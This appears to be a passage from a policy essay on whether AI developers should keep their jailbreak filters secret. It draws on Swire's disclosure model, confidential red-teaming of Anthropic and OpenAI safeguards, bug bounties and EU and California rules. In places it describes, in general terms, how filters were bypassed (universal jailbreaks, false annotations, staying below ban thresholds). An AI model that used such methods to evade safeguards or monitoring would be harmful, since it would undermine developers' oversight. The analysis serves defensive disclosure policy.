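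The case for secrecy also rests on how hard filters are to repair, since retraining one can take weeks. Security researchers can justify publishing a software flaw partly because the vendor can fix it. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed the problem within one business day.

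There may also be no particular line of code to correct. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that because data shape a machine-learning model, its vulnerabilities are often harder to pin down than ordinary software flaws, yet can be easy to exploit. Some people therefore think AI should model its disclosure norms on biosecurity rather than cybersecurity, a comparison that Hall and colleagues mention in the longer version of their paper. A biologist who discovers how to make a virus more dangerous can't expect people to be protected against it before the paper comes out.

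Publication also cannot be undone. AOL and Netflix could not take back the records that people had already copied. A company that regrets publishing its filter's weights would have to train a new filter that does not share the old one's mistakes.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Both sides have reasonable arguments, and which matter more depends on the system. In 2001 the law professor Peter Swire asked in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* why soldiers hide their defences while programmers insist there is no security through obscurity. He answered with the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives will walk around it next time and can tell others where it is.

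According to Swire, the value of hiding a defence depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and how easily they can share what they learn. Secrecy works best when attackers can use little from earlier attempts, whether their own or others'.

Swire imagines a program with 12 ways in, 11 of which have traps. An intruder who gets one attempt has a 1 in 12 chance of success. If failed attempts carry no penalty and the intruder remembers the traps, finding the safe way takes (12 + 1)/2 = 6.5 attempts on average. Ten intruders who work separately need an average of 65 attempts between them. If the first intruder tells the others which way is safe, the group needs 6.5 + 9 = 15.5.

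The defender can make an old map useless by moving the pits at random. Swire recommended that designers look for more ways to do this and suggested that companies might ship millions of slightly different copies of a program. Layout randomization works very similarly. The table applies his three questions to layout randomization and to a filter that is the same for all users.

| | Random memory layout | One filter for all users |
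|---|---|---|
| How often can attackers try? | As often as the program restarts | Very often, but flags can cost them accounts |
| What do they learn each time? | Very little from a wrong guess at the whole offset, everything from a leaked address | At most one bit from a bare verdict, more if the reply names a stage or category |
| Does it help others to share it? | The address rarely helps on another machine, though the flaw that leaked it may | A universal jailbreak works for everyone until the filter changes |

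A secret filter is most vulnerable when attackers share what they learn. Address-space randomization can give each computer a different memory layout, but all of a chatbot's users face the same classifier. Once one person finds a way past it, others can use it without searching for their own, as in Swire's example of video game players who post the way past a difficult level.

A chatbot's filter does have one advantage over software that people install themselves, because it runs on the developer's computers and the developer can cut off access by closing an account. In *Security & Obscurity*, a 2004 exchange on a security mailing list, Aitel objected to Swire that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary and never needs more than one copy. Swire replied that this isn't true when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access. A developer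 who published the weights would give up this advantage.

Swire treats surveillance separately. A trespasser who falls into a pit learns where it is, but one who walks past a hidden camera learns nothing, so the camera works just as well the next time. He concludes that openness may suit firewalls and packaged software while the details of surveillance stay secret. By that reasoning, developers have a better case for hiding how they monitor accounts than for hiding how their filters judge a single request. Bans still reveal something about the monitoring, much as publishing a hidden camera's pictures reveals that the camera exists. If a company closes every account at its seventh flag, attackers will soon learn to stay below that limit.

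The second factor, how much attackers learn, is the hardest to judge. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) warned that a defender who underestimates it will make bad decisions, and Swire agreed in a comment that it is often hard to estimate. The AI Security Institute used one-bit verdicts to find a universal jailbreak, although a developer might have thought such verdicts were safe to give out.

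By 2004 Swire had also added the benefits to defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes the later article, which asks how much a disclosure helps each side and gives a name to each combination:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

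Different facts about a filter call for different kinds of disclosure. A threat model is useful to customers and researchers but of little use to attackers, so it fits the open source case. The exact weights would greatly help attackers. They would also help the few researchers able to study them, but those researchers don't need the weights to be public. A newly discovered jailbreak fits the information sharing case, because other companies' filters may have the same weakness and their engineers need to know about it before attackers do.

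### Telling a few people

Developers can test a filter as if its design were public while giving the design only to people they trust. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both described doing this with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute.

Anthropic gave the testers prototypes of its filters before release, and versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the testers also received details of the architecture, a record of known vulnerabilities and the detailed content policy, including specific requests that the filters should block. They could also see the classifiers' scores, which ordinary users cannot. According to Anthropic, this access let them concentrate on promising targets instead of "searching blindly for weaknesses".

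The testers found several kinds of flaw. Certain false annotations could get a request past the classifiers entirely, and Anthropic patched that weakness. The testers also found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges. A patch would have stopped only that one version, so the company restructured its safeguards. If the testers had published the jailbreak immediately, attackers could have used it, or variations on it, throughout the redesign.

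OpenAI gave the UK institute similar help in testing OpenAI's biology safeguards from May 2025. The testers received unreleased prototypes, internal policy guidance and models with some guardrails removed. They could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI switched off its system for banning accounts. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams met roughly once a week. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to train the classifiers further.

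OpenAI stresses that real attackers would not have had these advantages, and that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without them. This fairly describes the risk at the time of the test, but a developer who follows Kerckhoffs's principle would still want to fix those failures, since a leak or a more patient attacker could expose them later. OpenAI also reports the institute's view that, by the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and drew many flags, so monitoring would probably catch an ordinary user who tried.

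Neither company lists the filters' weights among what it handed over, and neither reports how much more often the testers succeeded with inside information than without it. The public therefore learned that the filters had improved, but not how much they still depended on secrecy.

Governments can also share information with developers. Anthropic built a filter for nuclear weapons questions using a list of warning signs from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the contents with the company. Anthropic then ran hundreds of artificial test prompts through the filter, and the agency checked the results. The company said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards.

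Confidential testing can continue only as long as the developer is willing to allow it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK institute did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Later testing can still find problems, but only after launch.

In late 2026, both companies announced closer arrangements with outside assessors. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* described giving six people from the nonprofit METR access much like an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish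 independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

If these agreements extend to filters, the assessors could supply the missing comparison by publishing their success rates with and without access to the weights. Publishing those rates would not make the filter easier to beat.

### Reports from strangers

A few trusted testers will miss things that a large crowd would find. Anthropic says that public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they report, produce many varied findings, while expert teams are better at finding subtle weaknesses. In Park and Park's model, a bounty raises the reward for reporting a flaw, so more good hackers find it worth the effort to examine a closed system.

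The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute proposed building on this practice in a joint post in September 2025, which UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* introduces. They drew on the centre's existing guidance on software flaws to suggest principles for two kinds of scheme, which Professional Security reports as "safeguard bypass bounty programmes" and "safeguard bypass disclosure programmes". A bounty programme pays for successful attacks, while a disclosure programme at minimum gives people a proper channel for reporting them. They also warn that a company without the right preparation might mishandle the reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they considered the new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic potentially useful.

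Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, wrote that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. Hall and colleagues had reported in 2025 that many companies' terms of service forbid or discourage the testing needed to find flaws, and that some developers had instructed researchers to remove parts of their findings. A researcher who fears losing an account or being sued may keep quiet or post the jailbreak anonymously, neither of which helps the developer fix it early.

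FAR.AI urges companies to hide their filters, while its chief executive, Gleave, wants them to welcome reports of flaws. These positions are compatible because a company can keep its weights private and still promise not to punish people who test its product in good faith. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, which weakens the comparison with biosecurity. But fixing one jailbreak is easier than removing the weakness behind it, as Anthropic's redesign showed.

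Software researchers commonly use coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the vendor first and publish after a delay. For a filter, the delay may need to depend on the flaw. Once retraining has blocked a narrow trick, publishing it does little harm and may help other companies. If the attack is a general procedure that also works on the retrained filter, a fixed deadline could arrive before anyone has a defence. Researchers could then report that the attack exists, the resources it requires and its success rate, but leave out the working details.

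### What the law requires

Neither the European Union nor California requires developers to publish how their filters work. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires companies with the most capable models to make their safeguards robust against jailbreaking and to describe them in a report to the EU's AI Office. Companies have to publish only a summary, with a high-level description of the safeguards, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They may remove anything that would make the safeguards less effective.

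Companies that sign the code also promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, including the company's disclosure policy. That policy may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. A jailbreak that the company cannot yet fix could justify a longer delay.

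California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. For each new model, they must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must then describe the nature of the redactions and the reasons for them, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the full versions for five years.

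A company could therefore leave its filter's architecture, policy and threshold out of the Californian documents. But SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how the company manages them, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. So the company may not tell the public that its filter is robust when its own tests show otherwise.
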